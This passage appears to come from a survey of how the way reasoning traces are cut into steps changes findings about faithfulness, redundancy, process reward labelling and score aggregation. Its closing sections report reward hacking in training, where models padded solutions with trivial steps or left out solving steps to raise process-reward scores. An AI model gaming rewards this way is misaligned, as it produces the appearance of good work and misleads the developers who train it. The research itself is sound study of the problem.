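Cutting the trace differently can raise or lower the unfaithful share. Suppose D₁ is 2 and D₂ is 8, so unfaithfulness is 20%, and a new cut adds 2 to the total. If the graph records that C needs B, the added 2 goes to D₂ and the share falls to 2/12, or 17%. If the graph leaves out that link and the added 2 goes to D₁, the share rises to 4/12, or 33%. If the whole trace is one step and the answer needs it, unfaithfulness is zero for any model.

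Liu, Zhang and Lei limit this problem with a prompt that asks for numbered steps, three to ten where possible, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. They also ran a version without this format, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro divided the text into steps afterwards. For Qwen3-30B on MATH, unfaithfulness was 17.65% with the format and 27.84% without it. By comparison, when three different models drew the graphs for the same steps, the results were 19.16%, 19.77% and 20.86%.

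The format also changes what the model writes, so the cuts may explain only part of the ten-point gap. The main experimental result held in both versions. When the prompt secretly endorsed the model's original answer, unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.14% to 5.01% with the format and from 9.18% to 18.47% without it.

Liu, Zhang and Lei describe the results without the format as consistent with their main conclusions, but one pattern changed. They had found that unfaithfulness correlated with the model's uncertainty for steps near the answer, and that this correlation weakened or reversed for steps further back. For steps at least four links from the answer, the correlation was −0.12 with the format, using graphs from GPT-6.1 Terra, and +0.23 without it.

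## Which findings about the content and redundancy of traces survive a change of unit?

Many studies only describe traces. They count how often a model plans or checks its work, measure where it is uncertain, or estimate how much of the text it could have left out. Researchers can test these descriptions by dividing the same traces into different units, but few do. The existing tests suggest that the overall mix of reasoning types changes less than the number of units does. However, the tests are small, and in each one the researchers were defending a rule they had already chosen for dividing traces, so they had little reason to look for the division that would weaken their result most.

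### The mix of reasoning types

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the steps of mathematical traces into 17 categories, such as deduction, hypothesis generation and self-monitoring. Their main corpus has 277,534 steps, mostly from DeepSeek-R1. They labelled 9,841 of these themselves, starting from a model's suggestions, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label the rest.

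Chen and colleagues treat each paragraph as a step and allow it to have several labels. Across the corpus, 82.2% of paragraphs have exactly one label, about 16% have two and 2% have more. They take this as a sign that paragraphs are coherent units. Most paragraphs do stay within one category, but a paragraph could still contain only a small part of a reasoning step. If a model spreads one deduction over three paragraphs, each gets a single label. Smaller units will nearly always have single labels more often, so this measure can't show which unit is right.

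To check their choice, they split 100 randomly chosen traces into sentences.

| | Paragraphs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Units per trace | 111.7 | 182.3 |
| Units with one category | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Units with several categories, per trace | About 30 | About 20 |

The share of mixed units fell by more than half, from 26.8% to 11.0%, but their number fell by only a third. The rest of the drop in share comes from an increase in the total number of units. The sample also seems unusual, because 73.2% of its paragraphs have only one category, nine percentage points below the figure for the whole corpus.

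The mix of categories changed less. Deduction rose by 6.15% and information organisation, which includes restating earlier results, fell by 3.34% (both probably in percentage points). None of the other 15 categories rose as much as deduction or fell more than information organisation. Chen and colleagues expected both shifts, because a long derivation becomes many sentences of deduction, while a model often organises information over a whole paragraph.

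One of the paper's main results is that information organisation takes up a larger share of correct traces than of incorrect ones, by slightly more than four points. Switching to sentences moved the category's overall share by three points, which could affect this result. The difference would stay the same if the share fell equally in both groups, but it would almost disappear if the share fell by four points in correct traces and didn't change in incorrect ones. The check reports only shares for all traces combined, so it doesn't show whether the difference remains.

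The difference is uncertain even when the unit is the paragraph. In the paper's comparison of machine and human labels, it is only 1.1 points with the machine labels, and the interval from the human labels, −6.7 to +9.4 points, includes zero.

Another main result is that hypotheses came earlier in DeepSeek-R1's correct traces, on average 35% of the way through, compared with 47% in incorrect ones. These positions are counted in paragraphs, and the sentence check does not cover them. Counting in sentences would change them if some parts of a trace had more sentences per paragraph than others. The gap also clearly depends on the model, since it disappeared in traces from the newer MiniMax-M2, which Chen and colleagues also split into paragraphs.

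Merging labels can hide a difference just as merging text can. When Chen and colleagues combined their 17 categories into five groups, the group containing hypotheses and analogies made up almost the same share of correct and incorrect traces (14.7% and 15.1%). With separate labels, hypotheses and analogies were each more common in incorrect traces.

One of their findings does not depend on the unit. Models often keep checking after they reach a first answer. In DeepSeek-R1, this checking corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing their format. In QwQ-32B, it corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. These counts come from comparing the answers before and after the checking, so they stay the same however a researcher divides the text in between.

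### Similarity between traces in different languages

In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same questions in seven languages and compared the traces that led to correct answers. They scored each pair of traces on holistic similarity, which compares the whole texts, and structural similarity, which finds each step's best match in the other trace.

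Two traces can look alike as whole texts without matching closely step by step. Among the pairs in the top quarter for holistic similarity, 52.1% to 67.3% were outside the top quarter for structural similarity, depending on the model and benchmark. If the two scores were unrelated, the figure would be about 75%.

Sun and colleagues tested this result with only one way of dividing traces into steps, although they describe it as stable across step segmentations. Their prompt tells the models to begin each step with a numbered header, and they use those headers throughout the analysis. For their stability check, they kept only pairs of traces with equal step counts. The range became 49.5% to 71.0%, so unequal step counts do not explain the disagreement between the scores.

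Two traces with five steps each can still divide the work differently. Restricting the comparison to pairs with equal step counts also changes the sample. In the evaluation of DeepSeek-V3.2 on science problems, only 16.6% of pairs met this condition, and the result rose by 5.5 points, the largest change in any evaluation.

A smaller test in the same paper shows how much it can matter where a trace is split. It compares several Chinese versions of a trace with the English original, which considers whether Aristotle could have used a laptop.

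| Chinese version | Structural similarity | Holistic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.827 | 0.851 |
| One step left out | 0.746 | 0.848 |
| Some steps merged | 0.723 | 0.826 |
| Same content, split unevenly | 0.631 | 0.825 |

Splitting the same content unevenly lowered the structural score more than twice as much as leaving out a step did. This is only one constructed example, but it shows that a low score can come from dividing the steps differently as well as from different reasoning. The method already matches sentences within steps, so the researchers could test the main result by treating every sentence as a step, without generating new traces.

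### How evenly uncertainty is spread

Linguists have proposed that speakers spread information evenly so that listeners can keep up. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* tests whether something similar holds for good traces, using entropy as the measure of information. For each trace, the method is:

1. Average the entropy of the tokens in each paragraph, then rescale the averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
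2. Take the variance of the rescaled values. A high variance means that the trace is uneven as a whole.
3. Calculate the change from each paragraph to the next, and count the changes that lie more than three standard deviations from the average change. A low count means that the trace is locally smooth.

The experiment generated five traces per question, chose the one with the highest or lowest score, and checked how often its answer was right. The paper concludes that the best traces are locally smooth but uneven overall.

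It then repeats the analysis with two other segmentations: fixed windows of 2,048 tokens, and cuts at marker words such as "But" and "Wait". The repeats cover all nine combinations of three models and three mathematics contests, with 30 questions per combination. The table shows the number of combinations in which the results point in the expected direction.

| Segmentation | Locally smooth traces do better | Traces uneven as a whole do better |
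|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs (average of three runs) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Windows of 2,048 tokens | 0 of 9 (all tied) | 8 of 9 |
| Marker words | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 (2 tied) |

The paper calls both patterns stable, but for the windows this depends on counting ties as agreement. The size of the windows can explain the nine ties. Among m changes, none can lie more than √(m − 1) standard deviations from the average, so a change can pass the threshold of three only if the trace has at least 11 changes. That requires 12 windows, or more than 22,528 tokens. Every shorter trace has a count of zero, so in the ties the "smoothest" and "least smooth" traces were probably the same trace, chosen by default, and the windows are too large to test the local finding.

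The finding can be tested with marker words, and it holds in most combinations. The finding about whole traces holds less consistently. With paragraphs, selecting the most uneven trace gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 52% accuracy on AIME 2025, and selecting the most even one gave 33%. With marker words, the order reversed, with 27% for the most uneven trace and 43% for the most even. That gap is only five questions out of 30, so chance could explain it, but the pattern had already failed in three of the nine combinations with paragraphs.

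The rescaling may make the variance especially sensitive to where the trace is cut. A very short paragraph can have an extreme average, because it has few tokens to balance an unusual one. If that paragraph sets the top of the scale, the others move closer together and the variance falls. Merging the short paragraph with its neighbour could raise the variance again without any change in the text.

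### How much of a trace could be cut

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* measures redundancy by finding the shortest opening stretch of a trace from which the model can answer correctly. Starting from a trace that led to the right answer, the experiment forces an answer after successive steps, as the commitment boundary study does after each sentence. If k is the first step at which the forced answer is right, and N is the number of steps, then

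redundancy = 1 − k/N

A 40-step trace that is sufficient after step 4 is 90% redundant. Across four models and two benchmarks, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the median trace was sufficient after one step.

These steps come from the segmenter that cuts at blank lines and connectors and merges pieces of fewer than 12 words. The smallest possible k is 1, because the experiment includes no test without reasoning. If a model can answer a question without any reasoning, its trace will count as 80% redundant when divided into five steps and 95% redundant when divided into 20. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 5.5 steps and 67.5% redundancy, while QwQ-32B averaged 23 steps and 92.5%. Part of that gap in redundancy may come only from the number of steps.

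Including questions that the model can solve without reasoning also raises the overall estimate. The study of the commitment boundary left these out, which may be one reason it often placed the decisive point much later.

Long traces add another source of error because the experiment tests only about 30 cut-off points in each. According to the paper, this can lower the redundancy estimate by at most 3.3 points. That limit assumes that once the model can answer correctly, it does so at every later cut-off point. But a model can answer correctly after step 7, give a wrong answer from step 8, and return to the correct one only at step 20. If the experiment tests every second step of a 60-step trace, it will miss the correct answer at step 7 and record step 20 as the first, which lowers the redundancy estimate from 88% to 67%.

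Testing more points can raise the estimate through lucky guesses. Since k is the first cut at which the model answers correctly, a lucky guess counts even if the model is wrong at the next cut. Smaller steps give the model more chances to guess correctly early in the trace.

The paper tests its segmenter by varying the minimum step length. With minimums of 6, 12, 18 and 24 words, redundancy for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%. This suggests the minimum length matters little, but the test doesn't vary how the segmenter uses blank lines and connectors, and it covers only one model and benchmark. The figures also conflict with the main results, which give 69.0% for the same model, benchmark and 12-word minimum.

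Counting words instead of steps changed redundancy by at most 4.8 points in any combination, so the removed steps are about as long as the others. But this comparison doesn't test the segmentation independently, because the trace is cut at the same point for both counts.

In the same paper, deleting a single step while keeping the rest of the trace changed the answer for 4.1% of steps on GSM8K and 0.9% on the harder MATH-500. The paper attributes the lower figure to the longer traces that harder problems produce.

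The choice of reader had a much larger effect than the minimum step length. When GPT-4o mini read the same opening stretches of the traces and gave the answer, average redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, redundancy fell from 90.9% to 31.0%. The paper suggests that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from its own style of trace. Another possibility is that Qwen3 can solve many of these problems with little help from the trace, while GPT-4o mini needs to read more of the solution.

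## How does the definition of a step affect process reward models?

To train a process reward model (PRM), developers divide traces into steps, label each step, and train the PRM to predict the labels. The way they divide the traces is therefore part of the training data. In the studies described so far, researchers divided traces to describe or test them, and dividing them differently would not have changed the model.

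### Cutting and scoring as one function

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a PRM as a function that takes a whole response y and returns its pieces with a score for each:

f(y) = ((y₁, r₁), (y₂, r₂), …, (yₙ, rₙ))

The pieces y₁ to yₙ are consecutive and together make up y, and rᵢ is the score of piece i. An outcome reward model is the case with one piece, f(y) = ((y, r)). This definition makes segmentation part of the PRM, so two systems with the same scoring network but different segmenters are different PRMs.

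Sullivan and Koller apply the definition to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to one prompt and rewards each for its final answer. They prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward model whose steps end where responses in the group diverge. Suppose one response consists of the tokens JKLNQST, a second shares only its first five tokens, and a third shares only its first three. The steps of the first response are JKL, NQ and ST. The reward for each step is the average outcome of all responses that share the text up to the end of that step. If only the first response is correct, the rewards are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If the other responses in the group were different, they could change where its steps end, even though its own text stayed the same.

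Most process reward models (PRMs) treat a unit such as a line or paragraph as a step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training compares the PRM's predictions with labels only at step boundaries, such as newline tokens. A 700-token solution therefore provides one training signal per step, whether it has six steps or ten.

### Steps that people label

PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels, comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematical problems, or roughly 11 per solution. The researchers first fine-tuned the solution-writing model to separate its steps with newlines. The steps are small, and one consists only of "So the denominator is 3x-7". Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous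 cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion.

Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first incorrect step because they wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision. This rule limits the extra information in the labels to the position of the first mistake, and larger steps make that position less precise.

Another reason to stop labeling at the first error is that it can be unclear what makes a later step correct, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes. If a solution miscalculates x, the next line may follow logically from the wrong value. *AutoPRM* (2024) instead labels every step after the first significant error as incorrect.

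The two conventions respond differently to a change of unit. Take a solution of ten steps with its first error in step 4:

| Convention | Negative labels with 10 steps | Negative labels with 20 half-steps, error in the eighth |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Mark everything from the error on as incorrect | 7 of 10 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Halving the steps makes negative labels half as common under the first convention but hardly affects the second.

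### Steps that continuations label

Human labels are expensive. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists two common alternatives, which are to have a model judge the steps or to sample continuations from them. The second is Monte Carlo labelling. In an early version, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution N times from the end of the step, and the label takes one of two forms:

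soft label = correct completions / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion is correct, otherwise 0

Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and trained on hard labels, which fit standard language-model training. They acknowledged that the labels are noisy but found them good enough to train a useful PRM.

Some of the noise comes from lucky completions. If the true chance of success after a step is p, the hard label from N completions is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A serious error that leaves a 5% chance of success still gets a positive label 34% of the time with eight completions, and 56% of the time with 16.

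Completions can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first error in mathematical solutions by open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for the much harder Omni-MATH. Monte Carlo labelling would count all of these flawed solutions as successes.

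A positive label also doesn't mean the step is correct. In the passage about the framed picture, the first calculation leaves out the frame. If most continuations from that point include it, the step gets a high soft label, but an annotator checking correctness would mark the step wrong.

Some methods label a step by how much it changes the success rate. In one rule tested by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, step i is positive if

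pᵢ / pᵢ₋₁ > γ

where pᵢ is the estimated success rate after step i and γ is a threshold, set to 0.8 for their smaller model. This rule is sensitive to the cuts. If the rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 over one step, the ratio is 0.75 and the label is negative. A cut halfway, where the rate is 0.70, gives ratios of 0.88 and 0.86, so both halves get positive labels and the decline disappears from the data. Larger steps can hide an error too, because a drop and a recovery inside one step cancel out.

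Short steps that do nothing also add noise. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 before and after a step, and the researcher estimates each rate from 16 completions. Sampling error alone pushes the ratio to 0.8 or below about 28% of the time. On average, a solution with ten such steps would have nearly three false negatives, and one with six would have fewer than two.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) trains a PRM for software testing with Monte Carlo labels. Human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 step labels, or about 10%. They started from the existing labels, so they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen. At that error rate, if errors were independent, all the labels would be right in 72% of three-step solutions but only 12% of 20-step solutions.

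The number of steps also determines how much compute labelling takes. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 completions per step, and labelling with their 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. They report that most open reasoning models write more than 150 paragraphs per trace, so each trace would need at least 2,400 completions. They left such models out because of the compute required.

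Binary search reduces the number of completions needed to find the first error. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the search begins at the middle step. If any completion from there reaches the correct answer, the search continues in the second half. Otherwise, it continues in the first half. For 150 steps this takes about eight tests, or 128 completions at 16 per test, and splitting every step in two adds only one more test. However, a single completion that reaches the correct answer by luck, despite an earlier error, can send the search to the wrong half.

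### Why two benchmarks re-split their solutions

The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from 12 models that formatted text differently, so the paragraphs varied widely in size. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues worried that annotators could not apply one standard to steps of such different sizes. For example, their guidelines count a missing justification as an error, so an annotator might fail a step only because its justification came after the next blank line.

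They therefore replaced every line break with a space and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new blank lines. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they removed any solution whose final answer changed.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, applied the same approach to 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. They used Qwen3-32B to re-split the solutions and checked 360 by hand. The new steps were more even in size, and fewer were logically incomplete. They report that the model modified less than 1% of the solutions. If this figure comes from the 360 they checked, the model modified at most three of them, and the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

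As in *ProcessBench*, they excluded solutions only if the final answer changed, so some steps that the segmenter altered may remain. The annotators read the altered text, so their labels should match it, but an error in such a step could come from the segmenter rather than the model that wrote the solution.

Even with more uniform steps, experts often disagreed about the first error. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that *ProcessBench* kept, the first three experts all agreed on 80.1% of the error-free ones but only 47.8% of those with errors. Part of that gap is expected, because there is only one way to call a solution error-free and many places to put an error. Step size also affects agreement, since two experts who blame neighbouring sentences agree only if those sentences are in the same step. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed.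 Errors that build up over several steps may be especially common among the discarded solutions.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest PRM that Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench*, where solutions average 7.1 steps, and 37.4 on *LSR-Ben*, where they average 13.7. The low score on *LSR-Ben* comes mainly from missed errors. In solutions with errors, the PRM missed the first error 56.7% of the time and raised a false alarm before it only 16.6% of the time. In eight of the benchmark's nine fields, it correctly passed at least 83% of the error-free solutions. More steps give a PRM more chances to raise a false alarm, which could lower its score even if it judged each step equally well. But since false alarms were not the main problem here, the unfamiliar subjects are a more likely cause of the low score than the number of steps.

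### The *StepWiser* ablation

Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct test of how the definition of a step affects PRM training. They trained the solution-writing model to mark its own steps, a method they call self-segmentation. To create the training data, they had Llama-3.1-70B divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve a single purpose, and kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly. They then fine-tuned the solution-writing model on this data.

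The 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 averaged 9.6 steps with blank lines and 6.0 with self-segmentation, while its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same (44.2% and 44.7%). In one example, splitting at blank lines makes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" a separate step, while self-segmentation keeps it with the equations that follow.

They then trained PRMs, which they call judges, on both kinds of steps. Splitting at blank lines gave 5.46 million training steps and self-segmentation gave 3.46 million. At 16 completions per step, that is about 87 million and 55 million completions. The table shows the judges' average scores on the four parts of *ProcessBench*. Each score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. Absolute labels are positive if any completion succeeds, and relative labels use the ratio rule.

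| Labels | Training | Blank lines | Self-segmentation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Supervised | 27.5 | 27.2 | −0.3 |
| Absolute | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 | +3.7 |
| Relative | Supervised | 23.9 | 24.1 | +0.2 |
| Relative | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 | +5.2 |

Reinforcement learning gives better judges than supervised training in every comparison, with either unit, but the size of the gain depends on the unit. When the unit changes, the gain rises from 4.9 points to 8.9 with absolute labels and from 7.1 to 12.1 with relative labels.

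Xiong and colleagues also conclude that relative labels consistently produce better judges than absolute ones, but this looks less secure. It holds for their 7B judges trained with reinforcement learning, which scored 60.5 with the ratio rule and 53.8 with absolute labels. In the 1.5B ablation, however, absolute labels were 1.4 points better when steps were split at blank lines, and the two label types were practically tied with self-segmentation. The supervised judges also did better with absolute labels under both segmentations.

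Some scores on individual parts changed more than the averages did after supervised training. With absolute labels, self-segmentation raised the GSM8K score from 33.7 to 39.3 and lowered the MATH score from 37.1 to 32.1. After reinforcement learning, self-segmentation scored higher on all four parts with both kinds of labels. The largest gain was on olympiad problems, from 17.3 to 26.3 with relative labels.

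Xiong and colleagues suggest that self-segmentation removes noisy, uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to this noise. This explanation is consistent with the calculation for steps that do nothing, but the experiment does not rule out several others.

- Self-segmentation changed the model that wrote the solutions, so the two sets of judges learned from different text. The judges themselves probably also started from different models, because the study generally built each judge from the model that wrote its solutions.
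- The supervised judges give only a verdict, while those trained with reinforcement learning write out their reasoning first. With self-segmentation and relative labels, a reinforcement-learning judge without written reasoning scored 34.3. Most of the 12.1-point gain therefore came from reinforcement learning itself, but there is no matching test with blank lines.
- The researchers chose the threshold of 0.8 for the self-segmenting model. Smaller steps may need a threshold closer to 1, because each one changes the success rate less.
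- The scores have no error bars, and the solutions averaged only about 700 tokens, far shorter than the traces of current reasoning models.

*ProcessBench* also uses its own steps, however the judge's training data was segmented. This makes the scores comparable, since every judge must find the same errors in the same steps. But a language model created those steps, and each was meant to contain a complete move of reasoning, much as in self-segmentation. Judges trained on similar steps may therefore have an advantage on this benchmark that they would lose on solutions split at blank lines. A simple advantage of this kind should have helped the supervised judges too, but on average it didn't. Testing both sets of judges on the same solutions, segmented both ways, would show how much the match between training and test steps matters.

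### Does rigid splitting penalise valid steps?

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, argue that fixed rules for dividing reasoning into steps, such as splitting at newlines, often conflict with the reasoning's structure. They write that PRMs can then penalise valid partial steps only because the text was split in an awkward place. Their main example is code, where one line may make no sense without the block around it. Scoring every line adds noise and breaks up the syntax, while scoring whole functions leaves few training signals. Liu and colleagues similarly say that carefully chosen step units make labels more consistent.

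The survey reports no experiment to support its claim, and the *StepWiser* ablation supports it only in part. Judges trained with reinforcement learning did better when each step held a complete thought, but judges trained with supervised learning barely improved on average. If splitting thoughts across steps were a serious problem for PRMs in general, the supervised judges should have improved too.

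The ablation also doesn't show whether the judges trained on blank-line steps penalised valid partial steps. A judge that did so would raise more false alarms on error-free solutions, but the reported scores combine accuracy on those solutions with accuracy on solutions that contain errors. The improvement could just as well come from finding more errors as from raising fewer false alarms.

The labeling method also matters. With Monte Carlo labels, a step that ends in "we have:" should get no systematic penalty, because the completer can write the missing equation. Any negative labels would come mostly from sampling error. Human annotators, or a model that judges each step by reading it, might well mark the same step as incomplete. The prompt for the *StepWiser* judges states that a chunk need not contain any calculation, which guards against one version of this mistake.

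Zheng, Zhu and colleagues recommend that models learn where their own steps begin and end, which is close to self-segmentation. Letting models set these boundaries can create a different problem during training. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models split simple operations into extra steps to raise an average step score. The survey's case is strongest for code, where a line can depend on a bracket that closes much later, but the *StepWiser* experiments cover only mathematics.

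## What happens when step scores are combined or used for training?

Developers need a formula to combine a PRM's step scores for training and for best-of-N selection, in which they sample N solutions to a problem and keep the highest-scoring one. Many of these formulas depend on the number of steps, so a model can sometimes score higher by dividing the same reasoning into more or fewer steps.

### Five aggregation rules

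A solution with n steps has scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1. The table shows the results of five common rules for scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, before and after one step is split in two. It assumes that both halves keep the original step's score.

| Rule | Formula | Four steps | After splitting a 0.9 step | After splitting the 0.5 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
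| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₙ) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Last step | sₙ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The product falls after any split, because it gains another factor below 1. Both means move towards the score of the split step, so splitting a good step raises them and splitting a bad one lowers them. The minimum and the last-step score stay the same.

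The product of step scores can depend heavily on the number of steps. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.735 for six steps and 0.599 for ten, while the geometric mean is 0.95 for both.

The product is still valid if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, because it then equals the probability that the whole solution is correct. Ten steps have more chances for error than six steps of the same size. But if the ten steps are the six-step solution cut more finely, a consistent PRM would give the smaller steps higher scores. A step that scored 0.95 would become two halves that score about 0.975 each. The product would stay at 0.735, and the geometric mean would rise from 0.95 to 0.97.

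The stability of each rule for combining step scores depends on how the process reward model's (PRM's) scores change when steps are made smaller. Standard PRM training doesn't enforce consistent scores across step sizes.

### Deleting a step from a solution

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how the aggregation rule affects selection when a solution loses a step. The benchmark uses GSM8K and MATH-500, with 32 solutions per problem from the open model QwQ-32B-Preview. For each problem, the test works as follows:

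1. Each aggregation rule picks the solution with the highest score.
2. The test copies one solution, chosen by a default rule, and deletes a step that the argument needs. The final answer stays in place.
3. The shortened copy replaces another solution in the pool. The PRM scores the copy afresh, and each rule picks again.

Flip@32 is the share of problems for which the pick changes. Every rule uses the same solutions, scores and deletions, so any difference in Flip@32 between rules comes from the rules themselves.

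Zheng ran the test with seven scoring models on both benchmarks, for a total of 14 combinations. The product flipped more often than the geometric mean in all 14, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The gap averaged 9.6 percentage points and ranged from 0.7 to 26.7. The product was also less stable on average than the minimum (by 10.1 points) and the last-step score (by 12.7).

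The algebra explains much of this. If the other scores don't change, deleting step k changes the logarithm of each score by

product: −log sₖ

geometric mean: (average log score − log sₖ) / (n − 1)

Deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product of the scores. It raises the geometric mean only if the step scored below that mean, and the increase is smaller. In Zheng's example, deleting the 0.7 from scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 raises the product by 43% and the geometric mean by 5%.

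In practice, deleting a step also changes the other steps' scores, because the PRM is scoring a text with a gap in it. In all 14 combinations, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the gap. The two groups of deletions came from different questions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between rules.

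A flip could also occur because the copy replaced the solution that a rule had picked before. Zheng therefore repeated the analysis without those cases, which left 96% of the data. The average difference was 9.9 points, and in every remaining flip the rule switched to the copy with the missing step.

Deleting a step removes both its text and a factor from the product, whereas merging two steps removes a factor but leaves the text intact. The benchmark therefore shows that the number of factors matters with real PRMs, but it doesn't measure how often a new segmentation would change which response is selected.

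Zheng warns against treating stability as accuracy. A rule that always picked the first solution in the pool would be useless, even though it would never flip in this test. With a PRM from the Qwen family, the product and the geometric mean each picked a correct answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, the product was right 372 times and the geometric mean 369 times. Yet the two rules picked different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems. In most of these cases, both solutions had correct answers.

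In 200 cases where the rules disagreed after a deletion, most human reviewers preferred the geometric mean's pick in 113 and had no preference in 84. In 420 comparisons from the original pools, most had no preference in 374. The deletions expose a weakness of the product, but that weakness may seldom matter in unaltered solutions.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of aggregating step scores, which were to take the product, the minimum or the last step's score. They tested these on solutions to MATH problems from Google's PaLM 2. The last-step score did best, although they noted that earlier work had favoured the minimum.

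They attribute the difference to what the PRMs had learned. They trained theirs on soft Monte Carlo labels, so its score after each step estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly. Suppose these estimates are 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98. The problem was hard, but the model has almost certainly solved it. The last score, 0.98, takes the whole solution into account. Taking the minimum gives 0.40 and multiplying the scores gives 0.21, because both rules penalize the finished solution for the early uncertainty.

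If the same four numbers were probabilities that each step is correct, the first step would probably be wrong and the minimum would be the better guide. Snell and colleagues believe this difference in labels is the cause. Testing that would require training PRMs on both kinds of labels for the same solutions and comparing the rules on each.

The last-step rule uses only the final step's score, which makes the PRM work like an outcome reward model. Even so, their PRM clearly outperformed an outcome reward model built from the same base model. They suggest that step labels may help mainly by teaching the PRM useful representations, even if nobody uses the intermediate scores afterwards.

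Later evidence hasn't shown which rule is best. Zheng's results count against the product on stability, but with the Qwen PRM, the product and the geometric mean are too close in accuracy to tell which is better. The meaning of the scores still seems the best guide to choosing a rule.

### Rewards that favour more steps

Best-of-N selection chooses among finished solutions, whereas search and training can produce new ones tailored to the score. Snell and colleagues used a search that built solutions step by step and kept the highest-scoring steps. It sometimes produced solutions of only one or two steps, and in other cases added repetitive steps with little content at the end.

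In training, the incentive can often be read from the reward formula. *ScalePRM* used PRMs to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which marked its own steps with tags. One of its rewards was

reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the PRM marks correct, and y is 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. Take a rejected solution with four correct steps out of five. Its reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits the correct steps until there are 19 of them and still one error, the reward is 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38. Extra correct steps raise the reward whenever the solution contains an error, although they repair nothing.

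Even a gain of 0.06 can matter because the training method, GRPO, compares each solution with others for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the PRM gives every solution in the group the same verdict, only the share of correct steps distinguishes them, and the division magnifies even small differences.

During training, the average number of steps and the reward rose together. The model solved one problem in 19 steps early on and in 39 steps later, when it spread simple additions over several steps. This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that *ScalePRM* compared.

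A second reward, Selective Advantage, also led to more steps, even though its formula contains no step count. It reinforces tokens in a successful solution only in steps marked correct, and penalises tokens in a failed solution only in steps marked incorrect. The PRM had trouble judging long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. Under this formula, a long failed solution could therefore lose most of its penalty. Without a separate penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept growing.

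Adding up step scores creates a more direct incentive to split steps. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that point on. If scores are positive, splitting a step that scores 0.9 into two that each score 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that this sum made training collapse after about 25 updates. The model learned to write the high-scoring steps in which it thinks about the problem and leave out the riskier steps that solve it, rather than to split its steps.

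### Rewards that favour one step

Training methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so that the model learns from whether a solution did better or worse than expected. The choice of baseline can create an incentive of its own. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average step reward of the other solutions to the same problem, b, at every step. Leaving out the separate reward for a correct answer, the credit for the first step is then

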